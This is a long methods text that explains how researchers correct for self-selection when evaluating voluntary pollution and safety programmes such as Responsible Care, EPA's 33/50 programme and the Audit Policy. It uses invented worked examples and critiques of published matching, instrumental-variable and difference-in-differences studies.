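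Fixed effects also don't control for changes that coincide with joining. If a new chief executive signs up to the programme and closes the dirtiest plant, the programme's estimated effect will include the effect of the closure.

King and Lenox ran a second analysis that depends less on the switchers. It starts in 1987, so it includes three years when the founding companies belonged to the trade association but did not yet have Responsible Care to follow. It also measures the percentage fall in a company's total emissions, not its score relative to the sector. After 1990, non-members' yearly improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. The gap remained significant with fixed effects.

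This is stronger evidence than the fixed-effects result for 1990 to 1996, because the data now cover every founding member both before and after the programme began. The result still has more than one possible explanation. Responsible Care may have made its members complacent. Or, as King and Lenox suggest, it may have turned public attention to the companies outside it, which then cleaned up faster. The comparison would count that benefit against the programme. Non-members might also have caught up after 1990 without the programme.

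### Matching members with similar non-members

In matching, the researcher compares each member with non-members that have the same recorded characteristics, and uses the non-members' emissions to estimate what the member would have emitted without the programme.

With two or three characteristics, exact matches are easy to find. But ten yes-or-no characteristics already make 1,024 combinations, and many industries don't have that many firms. Researchers therefore often match on a single number, the propensity score, which is the probability that a firm joins given its recorded characteristics:

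propensity score = P(joins | recorded characteristics)

Researchers can estimate each firm's probability of joining, called its propensity score, with a probit regression like King and Lenox's. A large, clean firm and a small, dirty one can have the same score. But if a group of firms all had a 75% chance of joining, their recorded characteristics don't help predict which of them did. On average, the members and non-members in that group will therefore have the same mix of sizes, sectors and past emissions.

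An invented industry of 80 firms shows how this can change the answer:

| Propensity score | Members | Non-members | Members' average emissions | Non-members' average emissions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 30 | 10 | 90 | 100 | −10 |
| 25% | 10 | 30 | 40 | 50 | −10 |
| All firms | 40 | 40 | 77.5 | 62.5 | +15 |

Members emit 15 units more than non-members overall, but 10 units less than non-members that were equally likely to join. The overall comparison is misleading because three-quarters of members come from the dirty group, compared with a quarter of non-members.

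Matching needs overlap, meaning some non-members of the same kind as each kind of member. Suppose the industry also contains five giant companies, all of which joined. This is quite likely in practice. King and Lenox argue that a company such as DuPont has so much at stake in the industry's reputation that joining is in its interest regardless of what other firms do. A researcher can leave the giants out, but then the estimate excludes the members that may emit the most. If the researcher extrapolates from smaller firms instead, the estimate depends on a guess about how giants differ from them.

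After matching, researchers check whether the groups are balanced by comparing the members' average size, past emissions and other characteristics with those of their matches. They usually divide each difference by the characteristic's standard deviation, and many treat a result above 0.1 as a warning that the matching needs more work. The most informative checks use characteristics that were not used in the matching, because matching tends to make the groups similar on the characteristics it uses.

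The comparison assumes that, among firms with the same recorded characteristics, joining is unrelated to what their emissions would have been without the programme. Balance checks cannot test this assumption, because nobody can observe what members would have emitted without the programme. If the 30 members in the top row of the table had better managers than the 10 non-members, that could explain the whole difference of 10 units, even if the groups were perfectly balanced on size, sector and everything else in the data.

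### Facilities that reported their own violations

Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, used matching to study EPA's Audit Policy, a government programme but one that relies on companies to police themselves. If a facility discovers it has broken an environmental rule, promptly tells EPA and corrects the problem, EPA reduces or waives the penalty. In return, the facility is supposed to keep auditing itself. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003.

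To find out whether these facilities then had fewer accidents, Toffel and Short counted emissions from abnormal events, such as a ruptured tank, which the Toxics Release Inventory lists as "one-time releases". An environmental manager and a state regulator had told them that regular audits could prevent such events, for example by making sure the wall around a storage tank is in good repair.

They had enough facilities to match exactly, so they did not need a propensity score. Each match had to be in the same industry as the disclosing facility and have the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions under the Clean Air Act in each of the two years before the disclosure. They dropped any discloser without a match and ended up with 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed. So the result applies to only a fraction of the programme's participants, though some of the others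 were presumably missing because they were not subject to the Clean Air Act.

Toffel and Short followed the facilities from two years before the disclosure to five years after it, and added fixed effects. This let them compare the change at facilities that disclosed with the change at similar facilities that did not. Among the 5,582 facilities with usable data on accidental releases, those that disclosed had 20% fewer releases afterwards, relative to their matches (95% confidence interval roughly 12% to 27%). This is about 0.35 fewer releases a year, compared with an earlier average of 1.7.

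The fall was 23% among facilities with a clean record and 7% among those with recent violations. Only the first figure was statistically significant, and Toffel and Short conclude that self-policing helps facilities that already comply but not the others. The evidence for a difference between the groups is weaker than this suggests, with a p-value of 0.06 when they tested it directly. The interval for facilities with recent violations runs from a fall of about 20% to a rise of about 8%, so they may have improved as much as the average facility.

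They also checked whether accidents were already falling faster at the facilities that were about to disclose, and found no significant difference between the two groups' earlier trends (p = 0.37). This check was useful because accidental releases were not among the seven characteristics. It would have detected, for instance, whether facilities tended to disclose after an unusually bad year, when their accidents would probably have fallen anyway.

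Accident counts are so erratic that a comparison of members and non-members before the programme can miss a real difference in their trends. The economists Kahn-Lang and Lang warn against treating a failure to find a difference as proof that the trends were the same. They add that even identical past trends do not guarantee that the groups would have continued to move together without the programme.

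Fewer inspections could also have affected the figures. After facilities disclosed, regulators inspected them 17% less often than their matches. Facilities report their own accidental releases, so they may have become less careful to report every one, though better internal audits would raise the reported number.

### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

Suppose some facilities appointed a new environmental manager, who confessed to old violations and also replaced the leaking valves. Releases at those facilities would have fallen even without the Audit Policy. Toffel and Short had no data on managers. Neither matching on past inspections nor using fixed effects would remove this problem, because the manager was new.

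Nobody can rule this out, but a sensitivity analysis can show how much of it there would have to be. Toffel and Short did not report one for hidden factors, but their results are enough for a simple version. Suppose that a new manager cuts accidental releases by a fraction k, that a share p₁ of the facilities that disclosed had one, and that a share p₀ of their matches did. If the policy itself did nothing, the ratio of releases between the two groups would be

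(1 − k × p₁) / (1 − k × p₀).

This ratio must equal 0.80 to account for the 20% fall. Suppose 10% of the matched facilities had a new manager, and new managers cut releases by half. Releases at the matched facilities would then fall to 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95 of their old level. Releases at the facilities that disclosed would have to fall to 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 of their old level, so 48% of those facilities would need to have had a new manager.

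The same calculation works for other values of k. It also shows how common new managers would have to be for the result to lose statistical significance.

| Cut in releases by a new manager | Share of disclosing facilities needed to explain the whole fall | Share needed to make the result insignificant |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 35% | 25% |
| 50% | 48% | 34% |
| 25% | 88% | 59% |
| 10% | impossible | impossible |

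If new managers make only a small difference, they cannot explain the result, however unevenly they are spread. With a large difference, they could explain it if about a third of the disclosing facilities had a new manager, compared with a tenth of the others. That is plausible, because new managers may be more likely than others to look for old violations.

There is also a general formula, which works for any hidden factor. Let R be the ratio to explain, here 1/0.80 = 1.25. The threshold, called the E-value, is

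R + √(R × (R − 1)) = 1.25 + √(1.25 × 0.25) ≈ 1.8.

An E-value of 1.8 means that a hidden factor cannot explain the whole result if it is less than 1.8 times as common in one group as in the other and changes the rate of releases by a factor of less than 1.8. By comparison, smokers are more than ten times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, and only a very powerful hidden factor could explain that difference. An E-value of 1.8 is respectable for a study of this kind, but ordinary differences in management could still explain the result.

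The calculation cannot show whether the hidden factor exists, but researchers can judge how plausible it is by looking at the factors they did record. If a plant's size or compliance history, which ought to matter a great deal, is only weakly related to both disclosure and accidents, a much stronger unrecorded factor is less plausible. The best response to the table above would be to find out when the facilities changed managers.

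### Why studies of the 33/50 programme disagree

Careful researchers can account for which firms joined in different ways and reach opposite conclusions about the same programme. The best-known case is EPA's 33/50 programme. EPA ran it and set its goals, so it was not industry self-regulation, but companies joined voluntarily and faced no penalty for missing the goals or dropping out.

The EPA launched the programme in 1991 to cut national releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals from their 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) reports that the roughly 1,300 companies that joined had produced over 60% of the 1988 emissions. The country reached the 50% goal a year early.

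Innes and Sam (2008) report that earlier studies found larger firms were more likely to join, and that firms were partly motivated by green marketing and potential legal liability. EPA insisted that joining would bring no relief from normal enforcement.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, examined the chemical industry. After correcting for self-selection, they found that taking part led to a statistically significant fall in toxic releases between 1991 and 1993. Vidovic and Khanna (2007) examined firms in 19 industry groups and concluded that the fall between 1991 and 1995 came from an independent trend. (Madhu Khanna wrote the earlier study and Neha Khanna the later one.)

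Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, describe a third study, by Gamper-Rabindran in 2006, as finding significant reductions in some industries and for some kinds of release, but not in others. Literature reviews can count such mixed results as evidence for or against an effect, and Vidovic and Khanna call the study consistent with their own finding of no effect.

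Studies disagree partly because of which chemicals they include. Two of the 17 deplete the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, required countries to phase them out by 1996. Gamper-Rabindran excluded them because companies would have had to stop using them anyway. Bi and Khanna report that the two made up about 14% of the total in 1988 and fell by 86%, while the other 15 fell by 40%. These figures imply that the two accounted for about a quarter of the total decline.

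The national total is therefore a poor measure of the programme's success. But the treaty applied to participants and non-participants alike, so it would bias a comparison between them only if participants had more of the two chemicals to eliminate. In 1988, about 30% of participating facilities emitted them, the same share as among all eligible facilities, though the quantities may have differed. Bi and Khanna estimated the effect separately for the other 15 chemicals and still found a reduction.

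Earlier trends are a second source. EPA measured progress from 1988 but did not invite anyone until 1991, so a company could join and take credit for cuts it had already made. Of the fall between 1988 and 1995, 28% had happened by 1991. An invented example shows how this can mislead:

| Emissions | 1988 | 1991 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| Non-participants | 100 | 85 | 75 |

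Participants had been cutting 10 units a year since 1988 and non-participants 5, and neither group changed its pace when the programme began. Between 1991 and 1993, participants cut 20 units and non-participants 10, but that gap continued the earlier trends and so is not evidence that the programme had an effect.

According to Bi and Khanna, the 2007 study argued that Khanna and Damon's effect vanishes after allowing for earlier reductions and for changes common to all firms in a given year. This objection is serious but not decisive. Innes and Sam also allowed for common changes over time and still found a reduction across a wide range of manufacturers. In addition, a researcher who adjusts for an earlier trend has to assume that it would have continued. If the participants had already made the cheapest cuts by 1991, their progress would have slowed without the programme, so keeping up the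 old pace may itself have been an effect of the programme.

The studies also differ in which facilities they count as participants. EPA counted a company as a participant even if only one of its facilities had made a commitment. Bi and Khanna found that the participating companies in their data owned 5,832 facilities, of which only 1,033 had made a commitment. If those 1,033 each cut emissions by 10% and the rest made no cuts, a study that treated all 5,832 as participants would find an average cut of less than 2%.

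Bi and Khanna therefore measured participation by facilities' own commitments. They compared the 1,033 participating facilities with all other eligible facilities and found that participants' yearly rate of reduction was 35% higher. The difference came from facilities that joined in 1991, while those that joined later did no better than non-participants. The published version, *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012), also found a significantly faster reduction among participants, and a weaker effect when participation was measured by company.

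Vidovic and Khanna's 2011 study also used facilities' commitments and a similar statistical method, but found no effect. The main difference was that it looked only at companies that had joined, comparing 2,034 facilities belonging to 197 of them by whether the facility itself had made a commitment. Vidovic and Khanna chose this comparison because a company gets the good publicity if any of its facilities takes part, so they could test whether a commitment matters when it brings the facility no extra reward.

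That is a narrower question than whether the programme worked. If joining led a company's head office to order cuts at all its plants, the plants that had made no commitment would cut their emissions too, and the comparison would show no effect even though the programme had reduced pollution. Bi and Khanna's comparison includes companies that never joined, so it can detect such a reduction. But it is more exposed to self-selection, because those companies may differ from participants in many other ways.

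The studies corrected for self-selection in different ways. Most first estimated each firm's probability of joining, then used this probability instead of actual membership to estimate the programme's effect on emissions. Bi and Khanna point out that this works only if the equation for joining is right. It works best when that equation includes something that affects whether a firm joins but has no other connection with its emissions. Otherwise, the correction depends heavily on the mathematical form the researcher chooses. An early invitation from EPA gave a company more opportunity to join, but it was also related to emissions, because EPA sent the first invitations to the 600 companies with the largest releases.

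## Can an instrumental variable remove the bias from self-selection?

EPA's early invitations to the 33/50 programme would have been far more useful to researchers if EPA had chosen the companies by lot. Heavy polluters would then have been no more likely than other companies to receive one, and any later difference between invited and uninvited companies would have come from the invitation or from chance. Economists call such a factor an instrumental variable, or instrument. It affects whether a firm joins but has no other effect on the outcome. Good instruments are hard to find, but they correct even for differences between firms that nobody recorded, which matching cannot do.

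### How the method works

Suppose a regulator invites 100 of an industry's 200 firms, chosen at random, to join a programme. Any firm may join, with or without an invitation.

| | Invited | Not invited |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 100 | 100 |
| Firms that joined | 60 | 20 |
| Average emissions of all firms in the group | 96 | 100 |

Comparing the 80 members with the 120 non-members would bring self-selection back in. Comparing invited with uninvited firms is fair, because only the lottery separates them, and it shows a difference of 4 units. But that understates what joining does, since most firms would have made the same decision either way. About 20 in every 100 join without an invitation, and 40 stay out despite one. The invitation changed the decision of only the other 40. If their membership produced the whole difference, they must have cut their emissions by an average of 10 units:

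(96 − 100) / (0.60 − 0.20) = −10.

Researchers usually do this calculation as a pair of regressions, which lets them add controls such as size and sector:

stage 1: membership = a + b × invitation + controls

stage 2: emissions = c + d × predicted membership + controls

Stage 1 predicts a 0.6 probability of membership for every invited firm and 0.2 for every other firm. Stage 2 uses these predictions in place of the firms' actual decisions, so a firm's private reasons for joining don't affect the comparison. The result, d, is again −10.

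The −10 applies only to firms that join if invited and stay out otherwise. Economists call it a local average treatment effect. The average effect on all 80 members can differ, because half of them would have joined without an invitation. If the programme did nothing for those 40, the average effect on members would be −5. The calculation also assumes that no firm would join if uninvited but stay out if invited.

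An instrument must shift membership, which researchers can test in stage 1. It must also affect the outcome only through membership, a condition called the exclusion restriction. Suppose every invitation came with a booklet on saving solvent, which cut emissions by 2 units at each invited firm, whether it joined or not. Half of the 4-unit difference would then come from the booklet, and the true effect of joining would be −5. Researchers could not detect this from the table, because the 4 units combine the effects of the booklet and of membership.

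The error equals the instrument's direct effect divided by its effect on joining, here −2 / 0.40 = −5. If the invitation had led only 5 more firms in 100 to join, the same booklet would have produced an error of −2 / 0.05 = −40. An instrument that barely affects membership is called weak. It magnifies both small violations of the exclusion restriction and chance differences, and it pulls the estimate towards the biased one from an ordinary regression.

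A researcher with several instruments can partly check the exclusion restriction with an over-identification test. Each instrument gives its own estimate, and if the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, at least one instrument is probably invalid, or the instruments affect different kinds of firm. Similar estimates are weaker evidence that the instruments are valid, since instruments with the same flaw will give similarly biased estimates.

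### Instruments for joining Responsible Care

Companies were not randomly assigned to Responsible Care, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for circumstances that had pushed some of them towards joining. In their working paper, they tracked 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 companies from 1988 to 2001 and measured each plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee.

Some of their instruments rely on the fact that a company joins as a whole but pollutes plant by plant. For each plant, they recorded characteristics of the company's other plants, including how dirty their sub-industries were, what neighbourhoods they were in, and how much of their pollution fell under strict federal technology standards. In their example, if local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company. Dow's plant in Louisiana may then become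 a member for a reason unrelated to conditions in Louisiana.

The exclusion restriction fails if the clean-up in New Jersey affects pollution in Louisiana by any other route. Dow's engineers might use the same solution at both plants, or head office might fund the New Jersey clean-up by postponing an upgrade in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assume that new technology at one plant does not make it much cheaper to cut pollution at the company's other plants. That assumption is awkward because Responsible Care is supposed to work partly by spreading good practice between companies, and know-how that can spread from Dow to its competitors can presumably also spread between Dow's own plants.

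These instruments also don't exist for companies with only one plant, which account for a third of the observations. For the full sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used three others: the share of other plants in the same sub-industry that were in Responsible Care, whether the company had belonged to the trade association in 1988 and 1989, and whether it had been in Responsible Care the year before.

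Earlier membership of the association is the most promising of these instruments. Companies that already belonged when Responsible Care began were in the programme unless they left. They had joined for lobbying, publicity and technical exchange, so they can't have joined to get credit under the new programme for pollution cuts they were planning.

Companies did not join the association at random. If firms with complicated, politically exposed plants were more likely to join, and such plants are harder to clean up, the exclusion restriction fails. Controls for size, sub-industry and past pollution help only as far as they capture these differences. The association also continued its other activities after 1989, and this instrument can't separate their effects from those of Responsible Care.

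Last year's membership is much harder to defend as an instrument. It strongly predicts this year's membership, raising the estimated probability for a typical plant from 1.7% to 91%. But a company that joined last year because its reactors were old still has old reactors this year, so last year's membership carries over much of the self-selection that an instrument is meant to remove. It may also affect this year's pollution directly, if the codes take more than a year to work.

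Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated the effect of Responsible Care at +5% in the full sample and +3% among companies with several plants. Neither figure changed when they left out last year's membership. But both estimates rely heavily on earlier membership of the association, so their stability is little evidence that earlier membership is a valid instrument.

The instruments passed the formal tests. The statistic for weak instruments was 2,025 in the full sample, against a threshold of 11. Without last year's membership as an instrument, it fell to 62, against a threshold of 13, and to 21 among companies with several plants, against a threshold of 19. The over-identification tests gave p-values of 0.5 or more, so they provided no evidence that the instruments were inconsistent with one another. This is only mildly reassuring, because the two strongest instruments both reflect a company's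 long-standing decision to belong to the association.

### How much pollution could the estimate hide?

In an ordinary regression, members' pollution per employee was about 24% higher than that of similar non-members. With the instruments, the difference shrank to 5% (95% confidence interval −2% to +12%). If the instruments are valid, most of the apparent harm came from self-selection. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that firms that found it hard to cut pollution joined to look green.

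They conclude that even on the most favourable reading, Responsible Care reduced its members' pollution by no more than 2%. The figure needs care, because their equation includes the plant's pollution in the previous year. With pollution measured in logarithms, it is roughly

pollution this year = 0.9 × pollution last year + effect of membership + everything else.

The 2% is thus the effect in a single year, given how much the plant polluted the year before. If membership cut pollution by 2% every year and nine-tenths of each cut carried over to the next, the total would be 3.8% after two years and would eventually approach 20%. Likewise, the central estimate of +5% would eventually become an increase of more than half. These long-run figures are rough, because a small change in the 0.9 changes them a lot. Still, the interval is consistent with a moderately useful programme as well as a very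 harmful one.

The estimates for shorter periods are less favourable to Responsible Care. Members' pollution intensity was 9% higher than that of comparable non-members in 1990–92 and again in 1999–2001, though both differences were significant only at the 10% level. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also let the effect vary with a plant's characteristics, and found a significant reduction in only about 1% of members' plant-years. The dirtiest plants did best, perhaps because they had the most to learn from other members.

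The version published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies over the same years. It reports that Responsible Care raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% and their pollution intensity by 15.1%. Both figures are above the working paper's interval, even though the same researchers were studying the same programme.

Switching the outcome from pollution per employee to total pollution can't explain this, because both estimates are about 15%. The larger sample may have contributed, and so may the instruments. The published version no longer lists last year's membership as an instrument, although leaving it out made almost no difference in the working paper.

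How the researchers handled lasting differences between plants looks more important. When they replaced last year's pollution with a fixed effect for each plant, the working paper's estimate rose from 5% to 11%, but was still not statistically significant. A similar change in the published analysis would close much of the gap between the two versions, but it isn't clear how much each revision mattered. The choice between reasonable methods moved the estimate by more than the working paper's interval allowed for chance. The finding that is more reliable than any particular percentage is that neither version showed Responsible Care reducing pollution.

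### Did Responsible Care prevent accidents?

The national commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended that offshore drillers regulate themselves on the model of Responsible Care. According to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, nobody had yet tested whether Responsible Care prevented accidents. Their data cover 23,780 plant-years between 1988 and 2001 and include 304 accidents. The accidents come from the records of OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, which employers must notify when an accident kills a worker or puts at least three in hospital.

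Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that Responsible Care reduced its members' accidents by 69%, even though members had more accidents than non-members (1.59 per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12).

The reversal comes from a model called a bivariate probit. An ordinary probit gives each plant a risk score, calculated from its recorded characteristics, and converts the score into a probability using a bell curve. A bivariate probit does this for accidents and for joining at the same time:

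accident if β × membership + recorded characteristics > hidden threshold for accidents

joins if α × instrument + recorded characteristics > hidden threshold for joining

The hidden thresholds represent everything missing from the data. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran assume that the thresholds jointly follow a bell curve, and estimate a correlation of 0.29 between them. A positive correlation means that firms that were more likely to join than the data would predict were also more prone to accidents than the data would predict. After adjusting for this, they estimate β at −0.54, so membership appears to make plants safer.

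A plant with a 4.3% chance of an accident each year has a score of −1.72, because 4.3% of a standard bell curve lies below −1.72. Membership lowers the score to −2.26, which corresponds to a 1.2% chance.

| | Accidents per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
| Non-members, recorded | 1.12 |
| Members, recorded | 1.59 |
| Members with Responsible Care, estimated | 1.32 |
| Members without Responsible Care, estimated | 4.31 |

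The 69% is the fall from 4.31 to 1.32. (The 1.32 is lower than the recorded 1.59 probably because this last step uses only the plants' recorded characteristics, and leaves out members' hidden accident-proneness.)

The result depends on the 4.31, an estimated counterfactual rate nearly four times the rate at non-member plants. Over the members' 7,929 plant-years, it amounts to about 340 accidents, more than the 304 recorded at all the plants in the study. Members may have been more dangerous than non-members in ways the data don't show, but the difference would have to be very large for the estimate to be right.

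A stronger reason for doubt is that two of the estimates contradict each other. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran separately analysed the 212 accidents that involved either process safety, such as fires and chemical leaks, or violations of rules related to the codes. They estimate that without Responsible Care, members would have had 6.70 of these accidents per 100 plants a year, but only 4.31 accidents in total. This is impossible, because the 212 accidents are a subset of the 304. The estimates could contradict each other because they come from separate models, but at least one must be badly wrong.

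The estimates are also imprecise. Averaged over all plants, both members and non-members, the estimated effect is a reduction of 1.8 accidents per 100 plants a year, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of about 4.0 to an increase of about 0.4. This effect is significant only at the 10% level, and the effect on fatal accidents alone is not significant even at that level.

A bivariate probit can also produce an estimate without an instrument, from the assumed shape of the bell curve alone. This is a particular concern here because accidents occurred in only about one plant-year in 80, so the result depends on the tail of the curve, where there are few data to show whether the shape is right.

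The published version of the study, also from 2013, reports a second estimate that uses neither the instrument nor the assumption of a joint bell curve. Matching on propensity scores gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, less than a quarter of the bivariate probit's 2.99. If members would otherwise have had 2.25 accidents per 100 plants (1.59 + 0.66), that is a cut of roughly 29%. At $26 million of property damage per accident, even this smaller reduction would save the 1,037 member plants about $180 million a year, compared with about $800 million by the bivariate probit estimate. But hidden differences between members and non-members could still bias the matching estimate.

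### The instrument that changed sign

The accident study's instrument is the share of a company's toxic releases that consists of hazardous air pollutants, which the federal government lists as especially harmful. The Clean Air Act requires plants that emit a lot of them to install strict pollution controls. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran reason that companies with a high share must clean up anyway, so following the pollution code costs them little extra and brings good publicity. In their data, companies with a higher share were more likely to join.

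*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) predicts the opposite from the same law. A company that has just paid for compulsory controls may not want to pay for a voluntary programme as well, so a high share should make it *less* likely to join. The paper's estimates were negative, as were those in a later appendix, *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2017). The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors. The signs of the coefficients are comparable, but their sizes are not strictly comparable because the models differ.

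| Estimate | Years | Effect of the share on joining | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 1988–2001 | +0.34 | +0.24 to +0.44 |
| Li and colleagues, 2014 | 1996–2010 | −0.33 | −0.75 to +0.09 |
| Li and colleagues, 2017, smaller sample | 1996–2010 | −0.33 | −0.43 to −0.23 |
| Li and colleagues, 2017, larger sample | 1996–2010 | −0.17 | −0.57 to +0.23 |

The reversal doesn't by itself make the accident study wrong, because an instrument can be valid whether it raises or lowers the chance of joining. But the reversal undermines the explanation of why the instrument should affect joining. If a high share leads some companies to join and keeps others out, the instrument also violates the assumption that it doesn't push companies in opposite directions.

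One possible reason for the reversal is the period studied. The EPA phased in the pollution controls for chemical plants from the mid-1990s. In 1990, a company with a high share could expect to make large cuts soon and might have welcomed a programme that gave it credit for them. By 2005, it had probably already made many of those cuts.

Li and colleagues also used a smaller sample in the published article, with 10,315 observations from 1,136 facilities, less than half as many observations as in the accident study. In their 2014 paper, they had excluded facilities that moved in or out of Responsible Care when one company sold them to another, and those that stopped reporting to the Toxics Release Inventory. This made the comparison cleaner, but the excluded facilities may have been the ones where the share and membership rose together.

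Controls could matter because both the share and membership vary between branches of the chemical industry. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran controlled for the branch, employment and unions. The 2017 estimate from the smaller sample controlled for total emissions, the number of facilities and whether the company was publicly traded, but not for the branch.

However, Li and colleagues also re-ran the accident study's model on their own data, with controls for the branch and the neighbourhood, and the estimate was still negative. For 1995 to 2004, which overlaps with the original study, it was −0.65 (interval −1.31 to +0.02). The choice of controls is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though the re-run still lacked data on employment and unions.

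The results may also disagree less than they seem to. A company's share and its membership change little from year to year, so ten observations of one company contain much less information than one observation each of ten companies. Li and colleagues allowed for this in the 2014 estimate, and its interval includes zero. If the narrow intervals in the table were calculated without this allowance, neither sign is well established, and the instrument may be too weak to support the accident result.

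The re-run also changed the main result. For 1995 to 2004, the estimated effect of Responsible Care on accidents was +0.49, compared with −0.54 in the original study. A positive number means more accidents, but this estimate was not statistically significant. Li and colleagues found no significant effect for 1996 to 2010 either. They suggest that Responsible Care may have prevented accidents only in its early years, or that non-members later caught up. Both explanations are plausible, but a fragile method would produce the same pattern.

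### Do pollution rules affect accidents directly?

Even if the share reliably predicted joining, it would also have to affect accidents only through joining. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran give three arguments that it does. First, controls for hazardous air pollutants burn or absorb fumes before they leave the plant, whereas accident prevention involves measures such as guarding machines and keeping pressure from building up. Second, different agencies enforce the rules on pollutants and accidents, with little coordination. Third, many of the pollutants cause cancer or other slow diseases, which would not put three workers in hospital on the same day.

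The last argument doesn't hold for every substance on the list. The hazardous air pollutants include chlorine and methyl isocyanate, the gas that leaked at Bhopal. A company with a high share may handle more dangerous chemicals. The study's controls for industry and pollution intensity remove some of this difference, but probably not all.

Pollution rules can also affect safety through a company's budget. In *Dying to Survive*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied China's much stricter environmental law, which took effect in 2015. They compared changes in accidents in heavily polluting industries with changes in cleaner ones, and estimated that the law increased accidents in the polluting industries by about 60%. Listed companies in those industries also cut their safety spending relative to others, apparently to pay for pollution control. American companies in the 1990s faced different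 rules and finances, so the 60% estimate doesn't apply to them, but the study shows that the exclusion restriction can fail for reasons unrelated to engineering.

The direction of the resulting bias depends on the disputed sign. Suppose a high share directly causes accidents. If it also makes companies join, the estimate will attribute some of those accidents to Responsible Care and understate its benefit. If it keeps companies out, the estimate will attribute the extra accidents to non-membership and overstate the benefit. The accident study has only this one instrument in its main model, so it can't use an over-identification test to check for the problem.

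### Why might accidents fall when pollution doesn't?

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran believe that both of their findings are right. Reducing pollution often means redesigning a process or buying expensive equipment, and a company may gain little from it because the law does not regulate some of the chemicals in the Toxics Release Inventory. Safety can improve when managers simply pay more attention, fewer accidents mean lower insurance and legal costs, and workers have good reason to cooperate. Responsible Care encouraged this attention by requiring safety audits and a chief executive's signature on each annual report, and executives of leading companies pressured laggards at regional meetings. Managers may also have taken the safety codes more seriously because the programme began as a response to Bhopal.

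This explanation is sensible, and the matching estimate gives some independent support to the claim that accidents fell. But the contrast could also arise because the two studies corrected for self-selection differently, or because their instruments shifted the decisions of different companies. Before any correction, members looked worse than non-members on both outcomes. Correcting for self-selection moved both estimates in the programme's favour, from +24% to +5% for pollution and to −69% for accidents. The pollution study relied largely on companies' earlier membership of the association, while the accident study relied on their share of hazardous pollutants and the shape of a bell curve.

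Another possible explanation is that Responsible Care led members to find and report more of their pollution, which could have hidden a real reduction. Better record-keeping is much less likely to have hidden a reduction in accidents, because a plant is very unlikely to overlook a death or an accident that puts three workers in hospital.

A fairer comparison would study both outcomes at the same plants with the same instruments. The share of hazardous pollutants is unsuitable because it triggers controls that reduce pollution directly. Membership of the association before 1989 is a better instrument, though it has its own flaws. If estimates using it showed fewer accidents but no reduction in pollution, the difference between the two outcomes would be harder to attribute to the choice of instrument.

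## What can a change in a programme's rules reveal?

Good instruments are scarce, but programmes sometimes change their own rules, which lets researchers compare outcomes before and after the change. From 2005, the American Chemistry Council required every member of Responsible Care to have outside auditors certify its management system, while non-members faced no such requirement. If certification worked, members should have begun to improve relative to non-members around then.

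### How difference-in-differences works

The method subtracts the change among non-members from the change among members:

effect = (members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before).

In an invented example, the average emissions are:

| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Non-members | 60 | 50 | −10 |

Members' emissions fell by 20 and non-members' by 10, so the estimate is −20 − (−10) = −10. Members emit more than non-members in both periods, but a constant gap between the groups cancels out. The estimate assumes that members' emissions would have fallen by 10 anyway, as non-members' did, which makes members' counterfactual emissions 90.

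That step relies on the parallel-trends assumption: without the new rule, members' average emissions would have changed by the same amount as non-members' did. If the assumption is wrong,

estimate = effect on members + (members' change without the rule − non-members' change).

For example, members might already have been replacing old equipment, so their emissions would have fallen by 20 even without the rule. The true effect would then be zero, and the estimate of −10 would come entirely from the difference in trends.

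Researchers also have to decide whether "the same amount" means the same number of units or the same percentage. Non-members' emissions fell by 10 units, or a sixth. If members' emissions would also have fallen by a sixth without the rule, they would have gone from 100 to about 83, and the rule's effect is only about −3. When the groups start at different levels and emissions are changing, trends can't be parallel in both units and percentages.

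Even a small difference in trend adds up over a long study. Suppose members' emissions fall by 1,000 pounds a year more than non-members', both before and after a rule that does nothing. A study that compares the average for 2005–2010 with the average for 1996–2004 will find a false effect of −7,500 pounds, because the midpoints of the two periods are 7.5 years apart.

Researchers therefore plot the gap between the groups for each year before the rule. A gap that was already shrinking or growing is a clear warning that later changes may not be due to the rule. A steady gap is reassuring, but Kahn-Lang and Lang cautioned that it can't prove the trends would have stayed parallel without the rule.

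### What changed in 2005

Debra Phillips, then the managing director of Responsible Care, explained the new rule in the trade magazine *Quality Digest* in 2006. The association's board had decided in 2002 to overhaul the programme, partly because the law had come to require much of what it covered. In 1988, 87% of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements, but by 2002 only 25% did. Performance had levelled off in some areas, and outsiders were calling for independent oversight. Some members objected that certification would turn the programme into paperwork and that nobody had shown such systems improved performance.

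Members had to obtain their first certificates by the end of 2007 and renew them every three years. Auditors visited a company's headquarters and a sample of its plants. They checked whether the company had a system for setting and pursuing goals, but did not require it to meet any particular level of emissions or accidents.

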